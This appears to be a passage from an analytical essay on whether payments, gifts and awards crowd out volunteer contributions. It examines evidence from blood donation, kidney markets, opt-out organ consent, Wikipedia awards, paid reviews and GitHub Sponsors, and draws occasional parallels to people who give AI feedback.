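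The interval doesn't rule out a rise in the donation rate from 10 per cent to 15, which would be valuable to a blood service, so Niza and colleagues' conclusion that incentives don't increase donations and therefore waste money is too strong. Their main estimate used the $5 card from the trial that tested three sizes of gift card. Using the $15 card instead raised the combined odds ratio to 1.85, but widened the interval further, to between 0.83 and 4.11. The combined results make a large fall in donations unlikely, at least for small incentives like these.

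The five experiments provide very little evidence about cash, because only the Swedish one offered it. Niza and colleagues also seem to have entered its results wrongly. They report an odds ratio of 1.14 for cash, which would mean that payment slightly increased agreement. But 28 of the 85 paid students agreed, compared with 38 of the 89 unpaid ones, which gives an odds ratio of 0.66. To get 1.14, 39 of the 85 would have had to agree, and 39 is the number who agreed in the charity group. Correcting this would probably lower the combined estimate. It would also remove the review's only hint that cash might help, although 0.66 is too uncertain to show that cash does harm.

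### Donors who go elsewhere

In *Will There Be Blood?* (2012), Lacetera, Macis and Slonim studied nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives and ran a field experiment. Drives that offered rewards collected more blood, and more valuable rewards had larger effects. The share of would-be donors found ineligible did not rise. But a substantial part of the increase came from donors who switched from neighbouring drives that offered no reward.

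This displacement can make an incentive look more effective than it is. Suppose two neighbouring drives would each attract 100 donors. One offers a gift card and attracts 130, while attendance at the other falls to 90. The total rises from 200 to 220, a gain of 20 donors, but comparing the two drives would put the gain at 40.

Organisers of an unrewarded drive can also mistake displacement for crowding out when they lose donors to a rewarded drive nearby. Those donors are as willing to give as before but have found a better offer. Researchers who compare a paid feedback site with an unpaid one could make the same mistake if people can use both.

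In the gift-card experiment, researchers offered cards worth $5, $10 or $15 to some of nearly 100,000 people. Lacetera, Macis and Slonim (2011) report in *Rewarding Altruism?* that people were more likely to give blood if they were offered a card, and more likely still if the card was worth more. Those offered a card were also more likely to get others to donate. Some moved to the drives with rewards, as in the larger set of records. After accounting for all of this, the researchers still found that the cards increased donations.

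Donations dipped briefly after the offer ended, mainly because people had changed when they gave. Donors must wait weeks between donations, so a person who comes early for a gift card can't come again at the usual time. A researcher who stopped counting soon after the offer ended could mistake this dip for a lasting loss of motivation.

People who received a card as a surprise, however, were less likely to give blood later than people who received nothing. This is puzzling, because surprise rewards did no harm in the psychology experiments. The summary of *Rewarding Volunteers*, the version published in 2014, doesn't mention the result. The finding would need to be replicated before anyone relied on it.

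### When the reward ends

Crowding out should be easiest to see among people who already give for free. In *Blood Donations and Incentives*, Goette and Stutzer tested rewards on more than 10,000 previous donors in Switzerland over three months. Lottery tickets increased donations, especially among less motivated donors, and the researchers saw no fall afterwards. If the tickets had badly damaged donors' original motives, donations should have dropped below their old level once the tickets stopped.

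Evidence over a much longer period comes from Italy, where the law has given employees a paid day off for donating blood since 1967, although donating takes only about two hours. In *Time for blood* (2012), Lacetera and Macis used the records of about 2,600 donors in one town. Self-employed people and those without a job don't get the benefit, so the researchers could compare how often the same person donated with and without it.

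Donors made about one more donation a year, an increase of around 40 per cent, when they were entitled to the day off. They clearly valued it, since about 70 per cent of the employees asked for the certificate they needed to claim the day, and many donated on a Friday, which gave them a long weekend. People who lost the benefit, for instance by retiring, still gave almost as often as before. Lacetera and Macis suggest that the reward may have helped some people form a habit, though the donors who stayed may also have been the most committed ones.

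The Italian result depends on fewer people than the size of the records suggests. Only 159 donors with complete employment information were active in both periods studied (1985–89 and 2002–06), and 59 of them changed employment status in between. The records also begin long after the law took effect, so they can't show whether the law discouraged anyone from becoming a donor. National membership of Italy's largest donor association didn't fall after the law passed, which makes a large loss of volunteers unlikely.

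### Why two reviews disagreed

In 2013, Niza and colleagues concluded that incentives don't work, while Lacetera, Macis and Slonim concluded the opposite in a *Science* review, *Economic rewards to motivate blood donations*. The review covered incentives ranging from T-shirts to the Italian day off. Freakonomics' *Is Paying for Blood a Good Idea After All?* quotes the main results. Eighteen of the 19 incentives increased donations, and the exception was a free cholesterol test. The researchers had safety data for 15 incentives and detected no effect on safety. They also found no lasting fall in donations after rewards ended.

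Much of the disagreement comes from which studies each team used. Niza and colleagues accepted only randomised trials published by the end of 2011 and could combine only those that supplied suitable data, so their main estimate didn't include the Swiss lottery-ticket trial. The *Science* review also used newer trials and observational records, such as the Italian ones.

The two teams also summarised the evidence differently. Niza and colleagues averaged the effects of cash, T-shirts and gift cards into a single figure, which can hide a useful incentive among useless ones. Lacetera and colleagues counted how many incentives worked and found that 18 out of 19 did. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because a count ignores the size of each gain and several of the incentives came from the same study. Their review also relied partly on their own experiments.

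Mario Macis, writing for the World Bank, gives several reasons why the field results differ from those of the older surveys and laboratory studies. People often misjudge what would motivate them. In surveys, free cholesterol tests were among the most popular rewards, but they were the only incentive that failed in practice. Donors in the field also didn't know researchers were watching, so they may have worried less about their image. The rewards were usually gifts, which donors could take as thanks, rather than payments.

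The difference between cash and gifts matters a great deal when applying these results elsewhere. In an Italian survey of 467 donors, which Niza and colleagues describe, some said they would stop giving if they received €10 in cash, but not if they received a voucher worth the same. The survey recorded only what donors said they would do. The field studies don't contradict the Swedish experiment, because they mostly tested gifts and it tested cash. The blood evidence is therefore somewhat reassuring for a project that sends its volunteers an occasional gift card, but not for one that starts paying cash for each item of feedback.

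The reviewers disagreed about whether incentives increase the blood supply, but neither team found that they reduce it. Niza and colleagues warn that incentives could still change who gives, even if the total doesn't fall. In a 1973 experiment by Upton, compensation made people who had never given blood more likely to donate and previous donors less likely. Macis doubts the result because Upton mentioned compensation while recruiting participants, which may have affected who took part. The Swiss trial, which had far more previous donors, found no such drop among them.

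### Testing blood from donors who lie

Titmuss's worry about concealment depended on the lack of a test for hepatitis. Blood services now ask would-be donors about their health and recent activities, and turn away, temporarily or permanently, those whose answers suggest a risk. They also test donated blood for infections and discard any that tests positive. Testing will usually catch an infection that a donor has lied about, but it can miss a very recent one, before the blood contains enough virus or antibodies to detect, so honest answers remain useful.

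For example, suppose 10 in every 10,000 donors have an infection and conceal it, and payment raises that number to 20. Without a test, all 20 infected donations could reach patients. With a test that catches 99 per cent of infections, payment still doubles the number that get through, but only from one to two in every 100,000 donations.

Plasma, the liquid part of blood, once seemed especially dangerous. Solow noted that manufacturers often mixed plasma from several hundred people, so one infected donor could contaminate the whole batch. Niza and colleagues report that manufacturers can now destroy viruses while processing plasma, which has eased concern about paying donors. Destroying the viruses protects patients even when a donor lies and a test misses the infection.

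Blood services can also reduce the incentive to lie by rewarding everyone who turns up. A person who admits to a recent trip to a malaria region then still gets the gift card, which they would lose if the reward required a completed donation. Rewarding attendance "may be critical for blood safety", according to the *Science* review as quoted by Hensley (2013). Many of the programmes in that review worked this way, so their good safety record may not carry over to programmes that pay only for completed donations.

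Another weakness of the safety data is that one common measure, the share of people whom blood services defer, depends partly on donors telling the truth. If a reward attracted risky donors who lied well, the deferral rate might not change. Laboratory results are better evidence. Niza and colleagues report that in the gift-card trial, 0.12 per cent of donations were rejected where the Red Cross advertised the reward and 0.14 per cent where it didn't.

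They also report that the free cholesterol test in Goette and Stutzer's trial slightly increased the share of donations that the blood service rejected. This seems to conflict with the *Science* review's finding of no safety effects. The test may have attracted people who were worried about their health, so the mix of donors could have changed without anyone lying.

Both trials involved previous donors, whose blood had already passed the checks at least once. Titmuss worried mainly about new donors who needed money. Niza and colleagues cite two reviews that found more viruses in blood from paid donors, and a Lithuanian study that found poorer blood among people selling it for the first time. These studies compared different groups of people, so they can't show whether payment made anyone less honest. But they suggest that cash attracts riskier donors, and the gift card trials among previous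 donors don't rule that out.

Testing works for blood because an infection is present whether or not the donor admits to it. Researchers can sometimes check raters' work without relying on their honesty, for example by including questions with known answers. But there is no comparable test for whether a person sincerely preferred one chatbot's answer to another's.

### Policy since Titmuss

Titmuss had a lasting influence on policy. In 1975 the World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization (WHO), urged countries to build their blood services on voluntary unpaid donation. In 1997 the WHO recommended that all blood come from unpaid volunteers, but by 2006 only 49 of the 124 countries it surveyed had made this their standard. In a 2009 declaration, the WHO warned that paying donors could make it harder to maintain a supply from volunteers. The WHO still favours unpaid donation.

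The *Science* review called for the WHO to re-examine these guidelines, citing evidence that the emphasis on unpaid donors was unintentionally harming blood collection in sub-Saharan Africa. But Macis acknowledges that the best screening technology is not widely available in poor countries. Shortages give blood services there more reason to offer rewards, but they also have more reason to worry about whom the rewards attract because their testing is weaker.

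The European Union also still supports unpaid donation. A regulation it adopted in 2024 bars financial inducements for donating blood and other substances of human origin, but lets countries compensate donors for expenses and losses. Donors may not always see much difference between such compensation and a small payment.

US blood services still offer rewards when supplies run low. During a severe shortage in early 2026, the American Red Cross entered January's donors in a draw for a trip to the Super Bowl and offered $20 gift cards to people who gave blood from late January to the end of February, The American Bazaar reported.

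## What do organ donation rules show about payment and compulsion?

Living kidney donors undergo surgery and can donate only once, because the kidney won't grow back. Lacetera, Macis and Stith (2012), in *Removing Financial Barriers to Organ and Bone Marrow Donation*, put the risk of dying at about 3 in 10,000. Donating blood takes an hour or two, and the body replaces the blood. A reward that brings in many blood donors may therefore be too small to affect anyone's decision about donating a kidney.

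Most living kidney donors know the person they are helping. In Britain more than 90 per cent do, according to *Challenges and Opportunities in the Supply of Living Kidney Donation*. A woman who gives her brother a kidney wants him to live, and it's hard to see why she would want this less because other donors get paid. If payment crowds out kidney donors, the effect should be strongest among people who give to strangers.

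People can also donate organs after they die. Agreeing to this requires very little of them, but in many countries their families make the final decision at the hospital.

### Iran's paid donors

Iran is the only country where paid kidney donation is legal, and has allowed it since 1988. *Kidneys for Sale* (Moeindarbari and Feizi, 2022) describes how it works in the city of Mashhad. Patients with no willing relative register with a charity called the Kidney Foundation, which pairs them with donors by blood group and tissue type. Each pair then negotiates a price above an official minimum. The government adds a fixed sum, the "gift of altruism", whose value inflation had reduced from about $1,200 to $150 by 2022. Among 436 pairs from 2011 to 2018, the average price was about $4,400, less than two years' pay at the minimum wage.

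Researchers disagree about whether these payments displaced gifts from relatives and from the dead. Ghods, Savaj and Khosravani (2000), in *Adverse effects of a controlled living-unrelated donor renal transplant program*, argued that the programme had harmed both. Moeindarbari and Feizi also infer crowding out from the scarcity of unpaid donations in the Mashhad records. But the foundation serves patients who have no willing relative, so its records would contain few gifts from relatives even if such gifts were common. Five donors in the records did charge a close relative, though much less than strangers paid.

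By the end of 2005, Iranian surgeons had transplanted about 19,600 kidneys, according to *Iranian model of paid and regulated living-unrelated kidney donation*. About 15,400 came from unrelated living donors, 3,400 from living relatives and 800 from deceased donors. These figures don't show that payment displaced unpaid donation, because there had been so little donation before. *How a compensated kidney donation program facilitates the sale of human organs* reports only 112 kidney transplants in Iran between 1967 and 1985. Parliament also didn't approve donation after brain death until 2000, which is a simpler explanation for the shortage of deceased donors. Deceased donation then rose from 0.75 donors per million people in 2002 to 14.3 in 2019, according to *Organ Donation Motivators and Demotivators Among Families of Brain‐Dead Patients*. The market in kidneys from living donors may have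 slowed this rise, but it didn't prevent it.

The effect on relatives is harder to judge. A patient who can buy a kidney may prefer not to ask a sister for hers, even if she would agree. *The Iranian model as a potential solution for the current kidney shortage* presents this as an advantage because it spares relatives from family pressure. If patients stopped asking, relatives would donate fewer kidneys even if they were just as willing to give.

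Supporters of the programme also say it eliminated the kidney waiting list in 1999. Even if it did, the list had returned by the end of 2019, with 6,240 people on it.

### Covering donors' costs

The United States bans payment for organs but lets governments reduce the cost of donating. Between 1989 and 2009, some states gave donors tax relief or leave from work. Lacetera, Macis and Stith used the different dates of these laws to estimate their effects on real donations. They found no significant effect on the number of organs donated, but leave for state employees increased bone marrow donation in states where these employees made up at least 5 per cent of the workforce. Bone marrow grows back and is safer to give than an organ, so the researchers concluded that the benefits were large enough for marrow donors but too small for organ donors. They also found no sign that the quality of donated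 organs fell.

Since 2008, a federal programme has paid up to $6,000 of each low-income donor's travel and incidental costs. Schnier, Merion and colleagues, in *Subsidizing Altruism in Living Organ Donation*, estimate that living-donor kidney transplants rose by about 14 per cent at the hospitals that took part. They argue that the programme shouldn't crowd anyone out, because it leaves donors no better off than if they hadn't donated.

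The 14 per cent figure may be too high. The programme helped 426 donors in 2012, when there were 5,619 living-donor kidney transplants nationwide. Even if none of the 426 would have donated without help, the programme would have raised the total by only about 8 per cent. Hospitals also chose when to apply, and those with more willing donors had more reason to apply. Schnier and colleagues accept that they can't show the programme caused the increase.

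### Larger payments and pressure on the poor

Most research on larger payments relies on asking people what they would do, as Jackson, Haugen and Segev (2022) point out in a commentary on the Mashhad study. In a 2010 survey by Scott Halpern and colleagues, 343 Americans who were medically eligible to donate said they would be more likely to do so if they were paid, and the hypothetical payments didn't reduce their stated willingness to donate for free.

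Rodger and Venter (2023), in *A fair exchange*, cite this survey to support paying English donors about £35,000 each. Under their proposal, the National Health Service (NHS) would be the only buyer and would allocate kidneys by medical need, so rich patients couldn't outbid poor ones. Donors would have to ask for the money, and anyone could still give for free. Rodger and Venter estimate that each transplant would save the NHS about £186,000 over ten years after paying the donor, because dialysis is expensive.

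The main objection is that poor people would accept the surgery because they were desperate for money. Evidence from Iran gives some support to this worry. The Mashhad donors were mostly poor young men, and the donors averaged eight years of schooling. Rodger and Venter cite a study of 60 Iranian donors in which 22 per cent regretted donating, and report that 60 per cent of one sample hadn't been told about the risks and benefits.

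Rodger and Venter reply that coercion requires a threat, whereas a payment only adds an option. They point out that an independent assessor already interviews every living donor in England to check for pressure, and that relatives can feel pressure too when a family member may die without their kidney. The defence of the Iranian model adds that a ban on payment doesn't help someone facing homelessness or prison over a debt. That may be true, but such a person might refuse the surgery if they had another way to pay. Good screening would make donors more likely to understand the risk, but poorer people would probably still take on more of it.

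In Halpern's survey, payment raised willingness to donate about equally at all income levels. This is some evidence that payment doesn't put undue pressure on poorer people, but people who need money for rent may respond differently to a real offer than to a questionnaire.

Rodger and Venter also doubt that £35,000 would crowd out unpaid donors, because they think only small payments do that. They point to Iran as proof that payment can increase the total number of donations. But Iran started with almost no donors, while Britain had 1,039 living-donor kidney transplants in 2019–20. Donors who turned down the money could at least show that they weren't donating for pay, much as the Swedish students could by giving their 50 kronor to charity. Rodger and Venter suggest a pilot at one hospital, which would test these predictions on real donors.

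### Presumed consent, mandated choice and priority

Governments have also changed how people agree to donate after death. Under presumed consent, or opt-out, the law treats adults as donors unless they object. Under mandated choice, adults must record an answer, but they can say no. A priority rule moves registered donors up the waiting list if they ever need an organ. None of these rules forces anyone to donate, and priority works more like a reward than compulsion.

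Israel passed a priority law in 2008, and Schnier and colleagues cite early evidence that donation then increased. The law also removed obstacles for living donors, according to *Is the Canadian legal framework too restrictive and based on false premises?*, so priority may not explain the whole increase.

Requiring people to answer whether they want to be organ donors doesn't necessarily increase registrations. *Does opt-out legislation crowd out living organ donations?* (Felder and Abbasi, 2025) describes a field experiment by Judd Kessler and Alvin Roth on the wording of the registration question. Changing it from an opt-in format to a choice between yes and no had no measurable effect on how many people registered.

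The Netherlands has combined mandated choice with a default since 2020. Adults can register a yes or a no, or leave the decision to someone else, and the government records "No objection" for anyone who doesn't reply. By January 2026, the register showed 34 per cent yes, 31 per cent no, 24 per cent "No objection", and 11 per cent who had left the decision to someone else (Jansen, Wind and colleagues, 2026, *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation*).

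### Recorded consent and actual donors

Presumed consent became popular partly because of a 2003 comparison by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein. On average, 98 per cent of people counted as consenting in seven European opt-out countries, against about 15 per cent in four opt-in countries. But the 98 per cent included everyone who hadn't objected, whether or not they had ever thought about donating.

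Later researchers counted actual donors or transplants. Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*, followed five countries before and after they adopted presumed consent. Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, compared six countries that switched with 18 that kept opt-in. Felder and Abbasi compared 26 countries, of which only the Netherlands changed its rule during the study period.

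| Study | What it counted | Deceased donation under opt-out | Living donation under opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallacker and colleagues | Donors | Odds 1.7% lower (could be zero) | Not studied |
| Güntürkün and colleagues | Donors per million people a year | +1.2 (could be zero) | −4.6 |
| Felder and Abbasi | Kidney transplants per million people a year | +6.9 | −5.0 |

The large gain in deceased donation appears only when comparing countries with different rules, and these countries also differ in other ways. For example, most of the opt-out countries in Felder and Abbasi's data have a Catholic majority, while most of the opt-in countries don't. Following the same country through a change in the law avoids much of this problem, and the two studies that did so found little or no gain.

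People can easily credit a presumed consent law for a rise in donation that had other causes. Spain, for example, has the world's highest donation rate and adopted presumed consent in 1979, but donation didn't start to rise until ten years later. Dallacker and colleagues report that researchers attribute the rise to other changes, such as a national network of transplant coordinators. A more favourable review, *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2020), calls presumed consent promising but says it needs to come with support for families and good health care.

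When recorded consent doesn't lead to donation, family refusal is a large part of the reason. In the Netherlands, families refuse in more than half of the cases registered as "No objection". Dallacker and colleagues cite experiments in which people saw presumed consent as a weaker sign of someone's wishes than an active yes. That view is reasonable, since a person who never replied may have been willing, opposed or simply busy.

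In 2026, 58 per cent of Dutch adults had a register entry that permitted donation, but doctors obtained consent for only 35.8 per cent of potential donors in 2022–25. The consent rate was 33.8 per cent in 2017–19, and the difference could be due to chance. (The two periods appear to be swapped in Jansen and colleagues' table.) The share of potential donors registered as a no rose from 16 per cent in 2017 to 39 per cent in 2025. Since overall consent hardly changed, many of these people probably wouldn't have become donors under the old system either.

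In England, which also switched in 2020, the share of families who agreed to donation fell from 69 per cent that year to 57 per cent in 2025. A government-commissioned evaluation concluded that the new law was unlikely to be the cause, and public opinion of the NHS had worsened over the same period. Even so, a national working group advised staff not to bring up the law with grieving families, partly because doing so might provoke resistance.

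An AI company that collects users' chats by default could likewise record a great deal of consent without gaining any willing contributors.

### Does presumed consent reduce living donation?

Living donation fell by 29 per cent on average in the countries that Güntürkün and colleagues studied. They think people assume that presumed consent has solved the shortage, and so feel less need to give a kidney while alive. In one of their experiments, 1,721 Germans and Austrians imagined living in a country with either an opt-in or an opt-out system, where either 15 or 85 per cent of people were registered donors. When the figure was 85 per cent, participants in the opt-out group were less willing to donate to friends and strangers than those in the opt-in group, by a quarter to a third of a point on a seven-point scale. When it was 15 per cent, the differences were small enough to be due to chance.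 The system had no significant effect on willingness to donate to close family. Participants only stated their intentions, but the fall in living donation comes from real records.

Felder and Abbasi offer a different explanation, in which nobody becomes less generous. In their model, a relative donates if

αu − l ≥ p·αu

where u is how much the patient gains from a kidney, α is how much the relative cares about that gain, l is what donating costs the relative, and p is the patient's chance of getting a kidney from a deceased donor. Suppose αu is 10 and l is 6. Donating is then worth 4 to the relative. If p is 0.3, waiting is worth only 3, so the relative donates. If p rises to 0.5, waiting is worth 5, and the relative holds back despite caring just as much.

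To estimate the size of this effect, Felder and Abbasi used changes in deaths from accidents and violence, which affect the supply of deceased donors' kidneys but have little to do with relatives' generosity. They found that each extra kidney from a deceased donor reduced living donations by about 0.36. Doctors may contribute to this reduction. Felder and Abbasi cite a Spanish survey in which 83 per cent of patients on the waiting list hadn't been told about living donation.

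The two explanations together seem to account for at most about half of the fall of 4.6 donors per million. Güntürkün and colleagues note that altruistic donations make up 7 to 10 per cent of living kidney donations in the United States and Britain. The countries that switched had about 15.6 living donors per million beforehand, so if their share was similar, losing every altruistic donor would explain a fall of at most 1.6. The 1.2 extra deceased donors would supply about two kidneys, which by Felder and Abbasi's estimate would displace about 0.7 living donors, bringing the total to 2.3.

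The pandemic may explain some of the rest. The only three countries where the fall is statistically significant on its own are England, Scotland and the Netherlands, which all switched in 2020 or 2021. Güntürkün and colleagues still found a fall when they left out the pandemic years, so the pandemic probably isn't the whole explanation. The true fall could also be much smaller than their estimate, since the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 8.6 donors per million.

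If people do hold back because they think a default has met the need, telling them it hasn't might help. Güntürkün and colleagues tried this with 1,225 people in Switzerland, where voters had approved presumed consent in 2022. Participants who read that the new law wouldn't end the shortage were less likely to think there would be enough organs, but they were hardly more willing to donate a kidney than people who hadn't read this. A feedback project that starts collecting data by default could tell its volunteers that it still needs them, but the Swiss result suggests that this alone may not keep them contributing.

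## What happened when contributors to open knowledge were paid or given awards?

Wikipedia editors, product reviewers and open-source programmers (who write software that anyone may use and change) resemble people who give AI feedback more closely than blood or kidney donors do. They contribute skilled judgement, can do so several times a day, and can often see who else is contributing and on what terms. Awards that cost nothing have kept more Wikipedia editors active. Cash attracted new reviewers, but established reviewers took part less, and some programmers seem to have moved to different kinds of work after receiving money.

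### Awards on Wikipedia

Wikipedia editors can thank each other with a barnstar, a picture of a star that they post on the recipient's public page. Restivo and van de Rijt (2012), in *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, tested whether barnstars make people contribute more. They started with the most prolific 1 per cent of the 144,120 people who had edited the English Wikipedia in the previous month, then excluded administrators and anyone who already had a barnstar. They picked 200 of the remaining editors at random, gave barnstars to half of them, and tracked all 200 for 90 days.

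The median award winner made 60 per cent more edits than the median editor without an award. The paper also gives totals of 2.94 times the output of the month before the award for winners and 2.21 times for the others, a gap of only 33 per cent. If those totals include the earlier month, subtracting it leaves 1.94 and 1.21, which matches the 60 per cent figure. Both groups slowed down, as people picked for being unusually busy tend to do, so the award mainly limited the decline. Five of the winners stopped editing altogether, compared with 14 of the others.

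Twelve winners later received barnstars from other editors, compared with two people in the other group. These twelve had been no more productive than the other winners, so the first award probably drew attention to them. Some of the extra editing may therefore be a response to later awards.

The number of edits is an imperfect measure of work, because one person may save a whole article in a single edit while another saves after correcting each comma. *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards* (Gallus, 2017) instead counted how many newcomers came back to the German-language Wikipedia, where many leave soon after arriving. Each month, the project screened out vandals, advertisers and duplicate accounts, which left about 370 new editors. Gallus gave 150 of them, chosen at random, an award called the Edelweiss with Star. Each winner got a notice on their own page and a place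 on a public list backed by experienced editors.

The experiment ran for eleven monthly rounds and covered 4,007 newcomers. In the month after the award, 42 per cent of winners were active, compared with 35 per cent of the others, so 150 awards brought back about ten extra people. The effect on editing articles was smaller, with 36 per cent of winners doing so compared with 32 per cent of the others. The award also led more newcomers to help with coordination and upkeep, which many volunteers find tedious. Winners remained more likely to be active in each of the next four quarters. They wrote under pseudonyms, so the award could do little for their careers.

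Most recipients in both experiments probably didn't expect an award, and no money was involved. The results therefore fit the psychology experiments, in which praise increased people's interest and unexpected rewards didn't reduce it. They are less informative about leaderboards like OpenAssistant's, where volunteers know in advance what each task will earn them.

### Cash for reviews and answers

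Many retailers offer customers a small payment for writing a review. Burtch, Hong and colleagues (2018) warn that people who are paid may put in less effort and write short, uninformative reviews, or may feel they should be kind about the product.

In *Extrinsic versus Intrinsic Rewards for Contributing Reviews in an Online Platform*, Khern-am-nuai, Kannan and Ghasemkhani (2018) studied a review site that suddenly started paying for reviews. They compared the change in its reviews with the change on Amazon over the same period, which helps to remove trends that affected both sites. After the payments began, reviews became more positive and their average quality fell. Existing reviewers participated less, but the quality of their reviews didn't fall, so the drop in average quality must have come largely from a change in who was writing.

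For example, suppose regular reviewers write 100 reviews with an average quality of 8 out of 10. After the site starts paying, they write only 80, still averaging 8, while newcomers write 70 averaging 5. The total rises to 150 and average quality falls to 6.6, although no individual has become more careless.

The new reviews may have been more positive because a disproportionate share of them seem to have been for products that already had high ratings, which honest reviewers would tend to praise anyway. Similar selection would be a problem for a feedback project if paid raters gravitated towards easy or pleasant examples.

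Some sites pay only for good reviews. *Incentivizing Crowds and Intergroup Spillovers* (Zhou, Hui and Kwon, 2026) cites a study of such rewards, *When Paying Off for Reviews Pays Off* (Yu, Khern-am-nuai and Pinsonneault), as evidence that they can strengthen recipients' motivation. In the laboratory, performance-based rewards did the most harm when people got less than the maximum. Those people had just learned that they fell short, while someone who wins a reward for a good review learns that they did well, so the two findings need not conflict. A project that rewards its best raters would need to check how the other raters react.

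There is less evidence about question-and-answer sites. Zhou and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Wang and colleagues as a sign that paying people for some answers may increase their unpaid contributions. Research on programmers who also answer questions on Stack Overflow suggests the opposite.

### GitHub Sponsors

In May 2019, GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing open-source code, launched Sponsors, a programme that lets companies and individuals give money to developers. The developers generally still choose their own projects, though some offer sponsors a benefit in return, such as fixing their problems first. In 2026, GitHub's *$100 million for open source* reported that sponsors had contributed more than $100 million and that the programme supported over 70,000 developers and organisations. That averages about $1,400 each over seven years, although one developer said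 the money had allowed him to quit his job.

Conti, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Innovation in Open Source*, studied developers who had signed up to receive sponsorship by June 2022, only about a third of whom had ever received any. They give the number of developers as 14,892 in one place and 9,955 in another. They looked at three kinds of activity: creating repositories (project folders), opening issues (reports of problems with code), and making commits (saved batches of changes to code).

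| Activity | Change among those who signed up, after the programme's launch | Change after a developer's first sponsorship |
|---|---|---|
| New repositories | 54% more | 16% fewer |
| Issues | More | Fewer |
| Commits | More | No clear change |

The first column compares people who signed up with similar developers who didn't, and the second compares sponsored developers with those who signed up but never found a sponsor. At face value, the figures suggest a developer who used to start ten repositories a year would start about 15 after the launch and 13 after finding a sponsor. Conti and colleagues conclude that the programme increased output overall, but that receiving money crowded out some of the developers' intrinsic motivation.

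The measured increase may overstate the programme's effect. The researchers didn't know when each developer signed up, so they treated all of them as participants from May 2019 onwards. If a developer became very active in 2020 and then signed up in 2021, perhaps because their projects had attracted users, the extra work in 2020 would be counted as an effect of the programme. The two groups' similar trends before the launch don't rule this out, because a developer's activity could have risen between the launch and signing up.

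The fall in output after sponsorship also has several possible explanations. Conti and colleagues suggest that developers may take a payment as bad news about the work, but this fits poorly because developers know far more about their own projects than their sponsors do. The researchers also considered whether the sums were disappointingly small. GitHub at first matched up to $5,000 of a developer's sponsorship during their first year, so many developers' sponsorship income roughly halved when the matching ended. Their output didn't fall further then, which counts against this explanation.

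A simpler possibility is that sponsored developers spent more time maintaining the software their sponsors used. They were still working, since they saved changes to code as often as before. A company that sponsors a tool's developer probably wants the tool maintained, and might be pleased to see fewer new projects.

Medappa, Tunc and Li found in *Sponsorship Funding in Open-Source Software* that sponsorship increased maintenance work, such as reviewing other people's proposed changes, and left the amount of new code unchanged overall. But it reduced new work among developers who were more involved in the open-source community. That reduction is closer to what crowding out would produce, since these developers presumably had more intrinsic motivation to lose.

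Medappa and colleagues also tracked the same developers on Stack Overflow, where nobody paid them. The developers asked and answered fewer questions there, though they edited and reviewed other people's posts as much as before. The gain on GitHub was therefore partly offset by less unpaid help elsewhere. It's unclear whether these developers had become less willing to help for free or had less time. The money may not have been the cause, because an earlier version of the study, *Impact of sponsorship based funding on contribution behaviour*, measured the effect of being listed for sponsorship, whether or not developers received any money.

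A feedback project that pays volunteers for one task should therefore also measure how much they do on its unpaid tasks. Any drop in their work on other sites would be harder to measure, but it would also affect the total supply of volunteer feedback.

### What paid and unpaid contributors want

In *Towards Fair and Equitable Incentives to Motivate Paid and Unpaid Crowd Contributions* (2025), Wallace, Massachi and colleagues compared paid and unpaid contributors to the same dataset at the same time. They run Drafty, a public spreadsheet of computer science professors that any visitor can edit. In spring 2023, they recruited 115 people through Prolific, a site for paid online tasks, and offered them $8, $12 or $16 an hour to add missing professors. Regular visitors kept editing for free.

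The researchers checked the edits by hand and found that 96 per cent of the unpaid ones were accurate, compared with 76 per cent of the paid ones. Higher pay didn't improve accuracy, which was 79 per cent at $8 an hour and 73 per cent at $16, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

This doesn't show that payment makes people careless. In a survey, the unpaid contributors rated their knowledge of computer science at 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with averages of 2.4 to 2.9 in the paid groups. The unpaid contributors could also correct whatever they knew, whereas the paid workers had to find six facts about a professor they had probably never heard of.

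Each of the survey's 121 participants also chose between two imaginary tasks twenty times. The tasks differed in eight ways, including pay, length, difficulty and who was asking, and the researchers used the choices to estimate how much each feature mattered to each group.

| | Paid workers | Unpaid contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Most important feature | Hourly pay | Whether the task seemed interesting, ethical or helpful to others |
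| Pay cut they would accept on a $16-an-hour task if it became interesting instead of boring | Up to $3.23 an hour | Up to the full $16 |
| Length | The shorter the better | 15 minutes was as good as 5 |
| Working with others | Open to working with AI | Preferred working with people |

The unpaid contributors also preferred better-paid tasks, and the most accurate among them were especially attracted by a possible bonus for exceptional work. But everyone who finished the survey had a one-in-four chance of winning a $25 gift card, which may have put off people who dislike being paid. The tasks were also hypothetical, so people's choices don't show how they would behave after months of real payments.

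Both groups wanted to be able to see and correct their contributions afterwards, and neither was attracted by points or badges. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Wikipedia experiments, because a barnstar is a thank-you from another person, while points accumulate automatically. Feedback projects could easily let raters revisit their old judgements, and having experienced members thank raters may be a better use of effort than building a more elaborate scoring system.

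### Paying some volunteers and not others

Members of an online community, unlike blood donors, often know what others received, so a payment to one person can change how much the others contribute. A study that follows only the people who get paid will not measure this effect.

Gallus tried to avoid the problem on Wikipedia. The award page didn't reveal that a lottery had picked the winners, and the newcomers who missed out weren't meant to know the award existed. Earlier winners could also receive a second-level award, but Gallus didn't hand those out at random because people who had worked for one and failed to get it might be discouraged.

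Zhou and colleagues measured how a software project's unpaid contributors responded when outsiders could earn money for finding its flaws. In November 2013, Microsoft, Facebook and the security company HackerOne began offering $500 to $5,000 for finding unknown security flaws in widely used software, including the programming language Python. Python's maintainers, the core team who approve changes to it, judged the reports and so did not claim the rewards. The researchers compared them from 2012 to 2019 with the maintainers of the open-source version of Java, which wasn't in the scheme.

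After the scheme began, Python's maintainers reported fewer bugs than the comparison group. They also proposed fewer improvements, which earned no reward, and the total number of proposed improvements to Python fell. The quality of the maintainers' reports didn't change significantly.

Zhou and colleagues favour two explanations, though resentment is another possibility. One is that more people were hunting for bugs, which left fewer to find. The other is that maintainers who spent less time hunting learned less about the software and had fewer ideas for improving it. One maintainer told them that reporting bugs helps to reveal possible enhancements. But it isn't obvious why rewards for security flaws would make ordinary bugs much scarcer. The study also depends on Java being a fair comparison, although its findings held up when the researchers checked several alternative explanations, including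 a general loss of interest in Python.

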